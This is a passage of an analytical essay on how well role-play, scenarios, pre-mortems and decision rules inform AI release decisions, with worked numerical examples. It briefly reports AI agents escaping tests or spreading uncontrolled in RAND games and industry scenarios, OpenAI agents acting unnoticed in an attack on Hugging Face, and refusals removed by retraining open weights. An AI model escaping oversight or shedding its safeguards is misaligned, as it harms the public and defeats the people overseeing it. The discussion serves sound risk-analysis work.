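| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. Experience did not seem to help the game theorists. Those with less than five years' experience were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those with five years or more.

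Hardly anyone expected this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, mediators and police educators, to guess how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for role-play by novices and 30 per cent for novices' unaided judgement.

Simply imagining yourself in each party's position does not work nearly as well. Green, in *Role Thinking*, had 27 naval postgraduate students think through the roles in nine conflicts without acting them out. They were right 31 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, whereas groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. The difference probably comes from the interaction. A student alone can imagine making an offer, but has to guess how the other side will take it. In a role-play, another person actually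 responds, and may be angrier or more willing to compromise than anyone expected. (Recalling similar real conflicts helps too. Forecasters who did this systematically were right about 45 per cent of the time.)

Commentators on the 2002 results suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green looked for conflicts of the types game theorists prefer, and the game theorists' average accuracy rose from 26 per cent on the earlier conflicts to 39 per cent on the three new ones, where role-players averaged 63 per cent. But each new conflict had only ten role-plays and seven or eight forecasts from game theorists, so the figures for any single conflict are rough.

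There is also little independent evidence. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) reports an even larger gap. Role-players were right in 56 per cent of 143 predictions about five real situations, while unaided experts were right in 16 per cent of 172. However, three of the conflicts in the table come from earlier research by Green's collaborator Scott Armstrong, so the two sets of results probably overlap.

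A company deciding whether to release a model usually has a harder problem than these forecasters did. The forecasters chose from three to six possible decisions that a researcher had already listed, and the conflicts involved a few parties who knew about each other. Two employees can't role-play the thousands of strangers who might download a model, but they could role-play a regulator and a company that asks for another month to repair a safeguard, or a competitor's managers who hear that the company has delayed its release.

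Even an accurate exercise can't improve a decision if the people making it ignore the results. When New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a private company, role-played the managers of the competing generators. They disregarded the results because the behaviour in the role-play was so different from what they thought sensible. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

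### Scenarios as forecasts

Most scenario planning involves reading or writing stories instead of acting them out, and the evidence that this improves accuracy is weaker. In *The Use of Multiple Scenarios in Sales Forecasting* (1987), the marketing researchers Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol asked people to forecast the sales of several products. Some saw only past sales, while others also read several scenarios about how the market might develop. The scenarios did not make the forecasts more accurate. They also did not make people less confident, although planners often recommend using several scenarios to make people more aware of uncertainty.

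This is only one experiment, and the participants read scenarios that somebody else had written. People who write their own may learn more. The result also is not evidence against robust decision making, which does not depend on predicting which future will happen.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published a much more ambitious scenario, *AI 2027*. It describes how AI systems might come to automate AI research, and one version ends with AI killing nearly everyone. It gives numbers for many of the early steps, which is unusual for a scenario and lets us check those steps against later events.

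In early 2026, they compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. On the measures they could quantify, progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised towards 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a test score expected to rise by 20 points would rise by 13. They had predicted, for example, that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025. The best models that summer scored about 75 per cent.

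If the rest of the story unfolded at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in about May 2029. At 75 per cent, they would happen around November 2028. But there is no particular reason to expect the pace to stay constant. The later events depend on AI speeding up its own development, and without that they could come decades late or never.

The writers deserve credit for publishing numbers and then reporting that the numbers were too high. But they graded themselves, and they did so on the part of the story closest to the present, which is the easiest to predict. We also can't tell from the grade whether writing the scenario improved their judgement, because we don't know what they would have predicted without writing it.

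### How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that the first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, though neither had learned anything new about the election. The usual explanation is that we judge an event to be more likely if it comes to mind easily, and an event we have just pictured comes to mind more easily.

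If this explanation is right, an event that is hard to picture should seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) tested this with an invented disease. People who imagined catching it thought they were more likely to get it if it had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. So a company that asks its staff to imagine possible harms may overrate the chance of a dramatic attack on a hospital and underrate the chance of a gradual decline in the quality of medical advice.

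Extra detail can have the same effect. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, though an invasion was only one possible reason for suspending relations. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break and made a less likely story sound more believable. Norton's example of the motor with a shiny wattmeter, which looks convincing but could never work, shows the same weakness in thought experiments.

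People often think in scenarios to avoid the mistakes they make with probabilities. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes how analysts of AI in war, who find probabilities nearly impossible to calculate, imagine possible outcomes and their effects instead. This avoids some of those mistakes but has many biases of its own.

Breaking an event down into parts also raises its judged probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group to estimate the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Others estimated the parts separately and gave 22 per cent for heart disease, 18 per cent for cancer and 33 per cent for other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent. Naming the diseases made people think of deaths that the phrase "natural causes" had not brought to mind.

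The higher figure was closer to the truth in this case, since about nine in ten deaths were from natural causes. Unpacking an event can therefore correct an estimate that was too low, but it also raises estimates that were already too high. The person making the estimate cannot tell the two cases apart by intuition.

People underestimate the likelihood of whatever a list of possibilities leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) showed people a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start. When they removed three branches, including the ignition system, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" to about 47 per cent to account for the missing failures, but they raised it only to 14 per cent. Even experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. An accident tree or a list of misuse scenarios may therefore look complete, even to an expert, when it is not.

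In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on experts forecasting real political events, such as whether Canada would break up. After the experts worked through detailed scenarios for the different outcomes, their probabilities summed to more than one, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude each other. Their forecasts did not become more accurate either. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, apparently because they found something plausible in every scenario. These experts had usually been the better forecasters.

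We can make such probabilities add up to 100 per cent by dividing each by their total, so that 50, 40 and 60 per cent become about 33, 27 and 40 per cent. But this does not undo the effect of having imagined some outcomes more vividly than others. If a company writes six detailed scenarios in which criminals misuse its model and one vague paragraph in which nothing much happens, its estimate of the total chance of misuse will probably still be too high after the division. A simple precaution is for people to write down a probability for the whole class of events before they read any scenarios, and then explain what in the scenarios made them change it.

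### How far discussion changes minds

People might correct each other's mistakes if they discussed scenarios with someone who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, many of whom studied threats such as AI and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, first with people like themselves and later in mixed groups. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

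After months of this, the two groups were still far apart. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. (IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent", which leaves out the superforecasters.) In a later project, 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining their disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

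Discussion can be useful even when people fail to agree. They may learn exactly which assumption divides them, and a group that agrees can still be wrong. But the tournament is strong evidence against the idea that informed people will agree on the probability of a catastrophe if they talk for long enough. A company whose release decision depends on such a probability can expect its advisers to disagree even after a good exercise.

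In 2025, the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. The experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had seriously underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, an AI system achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

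People's accuracy on the early questions had no clear relation to their estimates of the long-term danger, so these results do not show who is right about extinction. The early questions may be too different, since predicting how quickly a system will learn mathematics does not require any view about whether people could control it.

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, while the tournament's forecasters underestimated it by a wide margin. Both careful debate and a careful scenario can therefore be wrong about AI within three or four years. The comparison doesn't show which method is better, because different people were answering different questions in different years.

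Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since run a Delphi study. According to IDM, 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, losses above 100 billion US dollars, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be over 85 per cent. They are not independent, since one disaster could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Tversky and Koehler's result is a reason for caution here too, because people who rate 24 risks one at a time may give a higher total than they would if asked only about a catastrophe from AI. The study is more useful for comparing risks. When the researchers modelled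 cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including unemployment and the concentration of power.

### What players found missing in RAND's games

The claim that exercises reveal gaps is stronger than the claim that they predict events, partly because people can check a gap afterwards. If players say that the government has no way to shut down a certain type of robot, someone can find out whether that is true.

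RAND's Infinite Potential games simulate crises involving advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. One RAND report covers 26 games run between June 2025 and February 2026 using five scenarios, among them a "Cyber Surprise" and an energy crisis in Europe. Players said what information, abilities and plans they would need if social trust, the economy and technical control all started to fail.

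The games are short. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which followed these steps:

1. Between 10 and 16 players take the roles of senior American officials advising the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Nobody has to prepare.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it.
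3. The players discuss their aims and options and recommend a response.
4. The story jumps forward a week. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that no one controls, and they are spreading through computer networks around the world.
5. The players recommend a new response and reconsider their first one.
6. RAND analysts go through the notes from all the runs and list what the players lacked.

The whole game takes two hours. RAND deliberately kept it short so that it could run the same scenario with many different groups.

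Players in every run wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from further action, for example around Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. Some players therefore looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

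They also found that they could not shut down only the most dangerous machines. The government did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and would need the cooperation of many companies, some of them abroad. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but most people with the necessary skills worked for AI companies. And there was no plan for finding infected systems and switching them off.

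Other scenarios produced partly different lists. In games about an epidemic made possible by AI, players wanted better monitoring of diseases and of who was obtaining dangerous capabilities (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven "Societal Warfare" games describes an imagined Chinese campaign that exploited Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

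These lists are useful, but they partly reflect what the scenario's writers chose. Players of Robot Insurgency wanted to identify the attacker because the first briefing withheld that information. Their responses depended heavily on who the attacker was, which is a more informative finding. The players were also not typical of the people who would make the decisions. Of 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in a single game. Most of the others were analysts.

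OpenAI later took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own models, which suggests that the players had identified a real problem. But in the game, a government was looking for an unknown attacker, whereas OpenAI had not noticed what its own agents were doing.

The four runs had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much the story and the roles added. A dozen officials might have produced the same list if someone had given them two hours and asked, "What would you lack in a major AI-driven cyberattack?"

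Finding a weakness is also much easier than fixing it. In 2019, the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a respiratory virus that spreads from China. It revealed confusion over which agency was in charge and a shortage of medical supplies. The United States still had both problems when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. The exercise had identified them correctly, but officials had lacked the time, money or determination to fix them.

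Exercises can also change which options people prefer. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied experts judging long-term investments in transport infrastructure. After working with one scenario, experts tended to favour an investment more if it would be useful in that scenario and less if it would not. Those who considered several scenarios moved towards more flexible investments. Flexibility is often valuable when the future is uncertain, so this is modest evidence that using several scenarios can improve a decision without improving predictions. The single-scenario result is less reassuring, because it suggests that whoever chooses the scenario can influence the decision.

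Scenarios can also lead analysts to consider events they would otherwise have missed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of AI catastrophes cannot assign probabilities to harms nobody has thought of, and tend to infer future risks only from past ones. It therefore proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, and then estimating the risks. Given Carroll's results, it would be sensible for different people to do these two jobs, because someone who has worked to make a catastrophe believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is.

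### Pre-mortems and crisis exercises

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, and that placing the event in the past made no difference by itself. The study did not test whether the reasons were correct, although supporters of pre-mortems often cite it when they say that the method makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

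The evidence that pre-mortems reduce confidence is better. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Confidence in the plan fell further among people who did a pre-mortem than among those who listed its advantages and disadvantages or simply criticised it. So exercises do not always make people more confident, and the effect depends on what people imagine during them. A company that rehearses a successful response to a leak may become too sure of itself, while one that starts by imagining a failed response may notice problems. Lower confidence is not always an improvement, since the plan may have been good.

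In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a terrorist attack that uses AI and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who worked on it, told the Harvard Gazette that the team wanted to help prevent such an attack, or at least prepare people for a better-informed discussion after the first one (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026).

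Casper expects the attack to involve either a poorly protected model on a company's servers or a model whose weights anyone can download. He thinks a company can protect a model on its servers quite well by combining many safeguards, such as filtering its training data, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring users. If the weights are downloadable, a user can remove the refusals by retraining the model, which costs a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says Hugging Face already has about 15,000 such models.

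When the company is deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the pre-mortem leads it to ask what an attacker would do first. An obvious answer is to retrain the model to remove its refusals. The company can then test how much this costs and how dangerous the retrained model is, so it does not have to rely on the imagined scenario.

A pre-mortem cannot show how likely an attack is, because it assumes that one has happened. When Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "something's eventually going to happen", he based this on how dangerous capabilities have spread in the past, not on the exercise. He also said that downloadable models lag about six months behind the best restricted ones, and might match the hacking ability of models such as Mythos 5 by around Christmas. We will soon be able to check the Christmas prediction, but the general one is almost impossible to refute because it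 has no deadline.

In the same month, Axios reported that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios in which AI disrupts banking, the internet, or power and water supplies. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the cause might be a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's tests, or a criminal who finds a new use for an available model. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*.

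The reported exercises concern what happens after a disaster, not whether to release a model. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* says that one focus is how to educate Congress after a major incident. NDTV reports that executives expect politicians to try to slow or stop AI development, and want to influence the laws those politicians consider. Such an exercise might prepare a company to answer difficult questions but leave out whether it should have released the model.

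The companies could use the same scenario for both purposes. If their staff can describe how a swarm might escape from a test and cut off a city's electricity, they can also ask which earlier decision made this possible and what evidence would have justified a different decision. Some companies may already do this privately, in which case the reports might not mention it.

Axios also found that many people in the industry expect a major incident within 6 to 12 months. They may know about dangers that outsiders don't, but anyone who regularly rehearses a disaster is also likely to overestimate its probability, for the reason Carroll identified. It would help to know what they expected before they took part in the exercises.

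### An experiment on release decisions

None of these experiments tested whether an exercise leads a company to make a better decision about releasing a model. Researchers could test this with realistic release files for imaginary models. Each file would contain test results, descriptions of safeguards, and plans for monitoring and withdrawing the model. Half would contain a serious flaw. For example, the filters might not cover contractors, as happened at Anthropic, or the only person who can shut down the model might be on holiday.

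The researchers would randomly assign teams of experienced staff either to work through scenarios or to spend the same time discussing the file with an ordinary checklist. The checklist teams are needed because spending another two hours on the decision might improve it even without scenarios. Every team would then approve, delay or restrict the release, estimate the probability that the file contained a serious flaw, and list the problems it had found.

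The researchers would have to count the sound releases that each team stopped as well as the flawed ones, because a team that rejected everything would catch every flaw. They could also compare the probabilities each team gave with the actual outcomes to see whether the exercise had made the team more accurate or only more confident. They should include flaws that none of the scenarios mention. If the teams with scenarios found more of the flaws their scenarios described than the teams without scenarios did, but fewer of the others, the exercise would only have shifted their attention.

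This would be a large study. Suppose teams with a checklist stop half the flawed releases, and an exercise would raise this to 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the researchers would need about 93 teams in each group. With four people in each team, that is almost 750 people. The study might be possible if several companies and governments took part, and it would cost far less than many of the mistakes it could prevent.

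Imaginary releases have no customers, competitors or bonuses, so people may reject them more readily than real ones. A second study could therefore follow real releases that companies can still reverse. Before each release, the company would decide at random whether to hold an exercise, and everyone involved would predict events that outsiders can check within six months, such as whether somebody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards. But even a large developer makes only a few major releases a year, so collecting enough cases might take many years.

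Neither study could directly show whether exercises prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare that the study would need an impractically large sample, just as Weinberg's experiment needed 8 billion mice. The researchers would also have to say in advance which releases were sound. That is easy when somebody has forgotten to switch on the filters, but much harder when every team understands the facts and they disagree about whether the benefits of a release justify its dangers.

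## Why the same scenarios support different rankings

Two teams can agree on every fact in a release file and still make opposite decisions, because scenarios do not come with a way of combining them. A small invented case shows how this happens. A company can release its model widely, so that anyone can use it, release it only to vetted organisations, or not release it at all. It considers three scenarios, and assumes that exactly one of them is true:

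- **Beneficial use:** no serious attacker is interested in the model, and no rival has anything similar.
- **Serious misuse:** a capable criminal gang is looking for such a model and will do as much harm as it can with whatever it gets.
- **A rival releases first:** another company is about to release a similar model.

The company gives each result a value in points, which cover everything it thinks matters, including harm to outsiders:

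| Option | Beneficial use | Serious misuse | A rival releases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 100 | −60 | 50 |
| Limited release | 60 | −30 | 20 |
| No release | 0 | −10 | −20 |

Serious misuse costs 10 points even without a release, because the gang has other tools.

### Four rules and three answers

A decision rule turns the values in such a table into a choice or a ranking. Maximin, the most cautious of the well-known rules, picks the option with the best worst case. The worst results are −60 for a wide release, −30 for a limited one and −20 for none, so maximin picks no release.

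Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, using the same measure of regret as robust decision making. In the serious misuse scenario, the best available result is −10, so a wide release, with a result of −60, has a regret of 50.

| Option | Beneficial use | Serious misuse | A rival releases first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Limited release | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
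| No release | 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 |

The limited release ranks first under this rule. Withholding the model ranks low because the company would miss so much if the model turned out to be harmless.

Equal weighting, also called the Laplace rule, treats all scenarios as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average. The averages are 30 for a wide release, about 17 for a limited one and −10 for none, so the wide release ranks first.

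To use expected value, the company needs a probability for each scenario. Suppose serious misuse has probability *p* and the other two scenarios share the rest evenly. A wide release is worth 75 on average if there is no serious misuse, and −60 if there is. The expected values are therefore:

- Wide release: 75(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 75 − 135*p*
- Limited release: 40(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 40 − 70*p*
- No release: −10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = −10

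The wide release is best when *p* is below about 0.54, the limited release is best from there to about 0.71, and not releasing is best above that. Equal weighting means *p* is one third.

So the company could defend any of its three options with the same table. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, but that the two usually lead to different choices. Maximin ranks each option by its worst outcome, while minimax regret ranks it by the furthest it could fall short of the best option for the same scenario.

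Both rules are attractive because they don't need probabilities, and organisations do use minimax regret for large decisions. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to 100 climate policies, each the best under one of 100 models of the climate and economy. The British electricity company National Grid has used the rule under the name "least worst regret", partly on the grounds that people tend to avoid risk and regret. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) criticises this justification as weak and objects that unlikely scenarios can count as much as likely ones. In the invented case, a gang with a one-in-a-million chance of existing would affect both maximin and minimax regret as much as one that almost certainly exists.

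The climate study also tries a version that minimises average regret instead of the largest regret. If the average is unweighted, this always picks the same option as equal weighting, because an option's average regret is the average of the best results, which is the same for every option, minus that option's own average result. In the invented case, the average regrets are about 17, 30 and 57, so the wide release again ranks first. A company that switches from the largest regret to the average therefore starts treating its scenarios as equally likely, even if nobody mentions a probability.

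### When one option dominates another

We can sometimes rank two options without weighing scenarios against each other. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. According to Manski, decision theorists agree that people should not choose a dominated option. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) make removing such options the first of two steps, provided that finding them requires no resources. The second step, choosing among the remaining options, is the hard one. They cite the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

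None of the company's three options dominates another. The wide release is better than the limited one in two scenarios but worse if there is serious misuse. If the company could rule out serious misuse, the wide release would dominate both alternatives and the choice of rule would not matter. Whether misuse belongs among the scenarios is therefore more important here than its exact probability, which is why Betz's distinction between verified and merely stated possibilities matters.

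Checking for dominance can remove weaker versions of an option. Suppose someone suggests a limited release with less monitoring, worth 60, −40 and 20. The original limited release dominates it, because it is equally good in two scenarios and 10 points better under serious misuse. But the two versions tie under minimax regret, since both have a largest regret of 40. Similarly, suppose the company withheld the model but published its safety research, and this added 10 points in the beneficial scenario. The worst result would still be −20, so this option would tie with withholding alone under maximin. The company can easily avoid these mistakes by removing every dominated option before applying either rule.

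Dominance itself is reliable only under two conditions. The scenarios must cover everything relevant, and they must not depend on what the company chooses.

Leaving out a scenario can change the ranking. The company prefers more monitoring because it can catch criminals, but monitoring also creates records of what hospital security teams ask the model. If thieves stole these records, they would learn where the hospitals are vulnerable. The version with less monitoring might be better in that scenario, in which case the original would no longer dominate it. Manski notes that decision theory assumes a list of "known unknowns" and does not cover possibilities nobody has listed.

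Dominance also fails if the choice affects which scenario comes true. Imagine a different model, for which a wide release is worth 100 without misuse and −20 with it, while a limited release is worth 60 and −30. The wide release appears to dominate. But if it makes misuse 80 per cent likely, and a limited release makes it only 10 per cent likely, their expected values are:

- Wide release: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−20) = 4
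- Limited release: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−30) = 51

The wide release is better whatever happens, yet choosing it makes the bad outcome much more likely. The main case avoids this problem because its misuse scenario is that a gang is already looking for a model, not that an attack takes place. The other scenario may still have this problem, because a rival that hears about the company's plans might hurry to release first. The company would then need separate probabilities for each option, and the thresholds of 0.54 and 0.71 would no longer apply.

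### Splitting a scenario

The number of scenarios is partly a matter of how people describe them. Suppose the company's security team replaces "serious misuse" with three scenarios, in which the gang wants to attack hospitals, banks or power stations. All three have the same values as before. Nobody has learned anything new about the gang, but equal weighting now gives a different answer:

| Option | Sum over five scenarios | Average |
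|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 100 − 3 × 60 + 50 = −30 | −6 |
| Limited release | 60 − 3 × 30 + 20 = −10 | −2 |
| No release | 0 − 3 × 10 − 20 = −50 | −10 |

The limited release now ranks above the wide one because splitting misuse into three kinds raised misuse's share of the weight from one third to three fifths. With five kinds of misuse, the limited release would tie with not releasing at all, and with six, not releasing would rank first. Someone enthusiastic about release could shift the ranking toward release by listing many kinds of beneficial use.

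This does not affect maximin or minimax regret, since repeating a column changes neither the worst result nor the largest regret. It also does not affect expected value if the company divides the same total probability of misuse among the three types. In practice people may assign a higher total, because naming the parts of an event tends to raise its judged probability, as Tversky and Koehler found.

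Hans-Werner Sinn (1980) defends equal weighting, arguing that someone who is completely ignorant would be wise to give each of *n* states a probability of 1/*n*. The weights then depend on *n*, and if the company knows nothing about the gang's target, counting misuse as three states seems as reasonable as counting it as one. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone who knew nothing would have the same degree of belief in "serious misuse" as in "serious misuse against a bank". But the probability of serious misuse is the sum of the probabilities of its three types, and these cannot all equal the total unless it is zero.

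### Adding an option

Another weakness of minimax regret is that its rankings depend on which options are listed. Suppose a manager adds a rushed release, which would get the model to customers several weeks sooner but with unfinished safeguards. It is worth −50 in the beneficial scenario, −100 under serious misuse and 90 if a rival is about to release.

The rushed release does not rank first under any of the rules with the probabilities used so far. It has the lowest worst-case value, the largest regret (150) and the lowest average (−20), and its expected value of 20 − 120*p* is always below that of the wide release. However, it is not dominated, because it is the best option if a rival is about to release. If the company thought this scenario 80 per cent likely and the others 10 per cent each, the rushed release would have an expected value of 57, compared with 44 for the wide release.

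Although minimax regret ranks the rushed release last, adding it changes which option comes first. The best possible result in the rival scenario rises from 50 to 90, so every other option's regret in that scenario goes up by 40:

| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 50 | 50 |
| Limited release | 40 | 70 |
| No release | 100 | 110 |
| Rushed release | not on the list | 150 |

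The rule now picks the wide release. Removing an option can have the same effect. If a regulator required the company to release the model in some form, the largest regret would be 30 for the wide release and 40 for the limited release. The company would then switch from limited to wide because it had lost the option of no release, even though it would not have chosen that option.

One defence of this is that regret should depend on what was possible. If the company could have had 90 points, getting only 20 is a bigger missed opportunity. New options can also carry information. For example, discovering that a rushed release is feasible might suggest that the rival could rush one too, which would be a good reason to reconsider the probabilities. But in this case neither the scenarios nor the values of the old options changed, and it is strange to choose between two releases based on a third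 that nobody wants. Doing so also gives a manager who favours the wide release a reason to put the rushed one on the list.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example in which minimax regret produces circular preferences. When only two of the three options are available at a time, it prefers *y* to *x*, *z* to *y*, and *x* to *z*. The rule can also pick an option that would not have the highest expected value under any probabilities. This would happen here if the limited release were worth only 52, −40 and 15 in the three scenarios, because its largest regret would be 48, still less than the wide release's 50. But if the company drew lots, with a 55 per cent chance of a wide release and a 45 per cent chance of none, it would average 55, −37.5 and 18.5, which is better in every scenario. So whatever probabilities the company assigned to the scenarios, either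 the wide release or no release would have a higher expected value than the limited one.

Manski gives a more favourable example of mixing options, in which a health planner gives one treatment to some patients and another to the rest. Under minimax regret, the planner should do this when nobody knows which treatment is better, because it limits how wrong the planner can be. If the company could release its model widely in two thirds of the world and not at all in the remaining third, and every value scaled in proportion, its largest regret would be about 33, lower than for any of the original three options. But the effects of a regional release can't be kept separate the way patients' treatments can, because a gang can use a model in one country to attack a hospital in another.

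### Milnor's theorem

It is natural to look for a better rule that avoids all of these problems. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied what such a rule would have to be like, and published the work as a book chapter in 1954. He listed ten plausible conditions for ranking options without probabilities, and showed that no rule can meet all of them. Six are enough to produce the conflict:

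1. The rule ranks all the options, without going in circles.
2. The ranking does not depend on the names or order of the options and scenarios.
3. An option that is better in every scenario ranks higher.
4. Adding an option does not change how the others rank against each other.
5. Adding the same amount to every option's value in one scenario does not change the ranking.
6. Splitting a scenario into identical copies does not change the ranking.

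Milnor proved that only equal weighting meets the first five conditions. But equal weighting fails the sixth, as the three types of misuse showed, so no rule can meet all six.

Maximin breaks only the condition about adding the same amount. Suppose a government fund would repair hospitals after serious misuse, which is worth 50 points whatever the company does. The misuse column becomes −10, 20 and 40. The worst results are now −10 for a wide release, 20 for a limited one and −20 for none, so maximin switches from no release to the limited release. If the fund were worth 100 points, maximin would pick the wide release. It is odd for the fund to change the choice when it adds the same amount to every option. A supporter of maximin could reply that people can reasonably take more chances once they are protected from the worst outcome.

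| Rule | Condition it breaks | What happens in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Adding the same amount to one scenario changes nothing | The fund changes the choice from no release to limited |
| Minimax regret | Adding an option does not reorder the others | The rushed release changes the choice from limited to wide |
| Equal weighting | Splitting a scenario changes nothing | Three types of misuse change the choice from wide to limited |
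| Expected value | The names of the scenarios do not matter | Swapping the values of a likely and an unlikely scenario can change the choice |

Expected value uses probabilities, which the other rules do without, so it is not really a counterexample to the theorem. Probabilities are meant to let a decision rule treat a likely scenario differently from an unlikely one.

Since the fund leaves some room for argument, one might hope to escape by giving up the condition that maximin breaks. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that this is not enough if we also insist on full dominance, so that an option ranks higher if it is better in one scenario and no worse in any other. His proof needs only three options. Option A is worth 2 in the first scenario and 1 in the second, and option B is worth 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If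 nobody knows which scenario is more likely, A and B should rank equally. Now split the second scenario into two identical copies and add option C:

| Option | First scenario | Second scenario, copy 1 | Second scenario, copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If splitting a scenario and adding an option change nothing, A and B still rank equally. B and C also rank equally, because they differ only in which of two scenarios has the 1 and which has the 2. So A and C must rank equally. But C is better than A in the middle column and just as good in the others, so C dominates A.

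Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to equal weighting would count against every plausible rule, because all of them depend in some way on how people divide up the scenarios. He considers treating two scenarios as different only when some possible option would have different results in them. This would give a less arbitrary list, but probably an enormous one, and he leaves the problem open.

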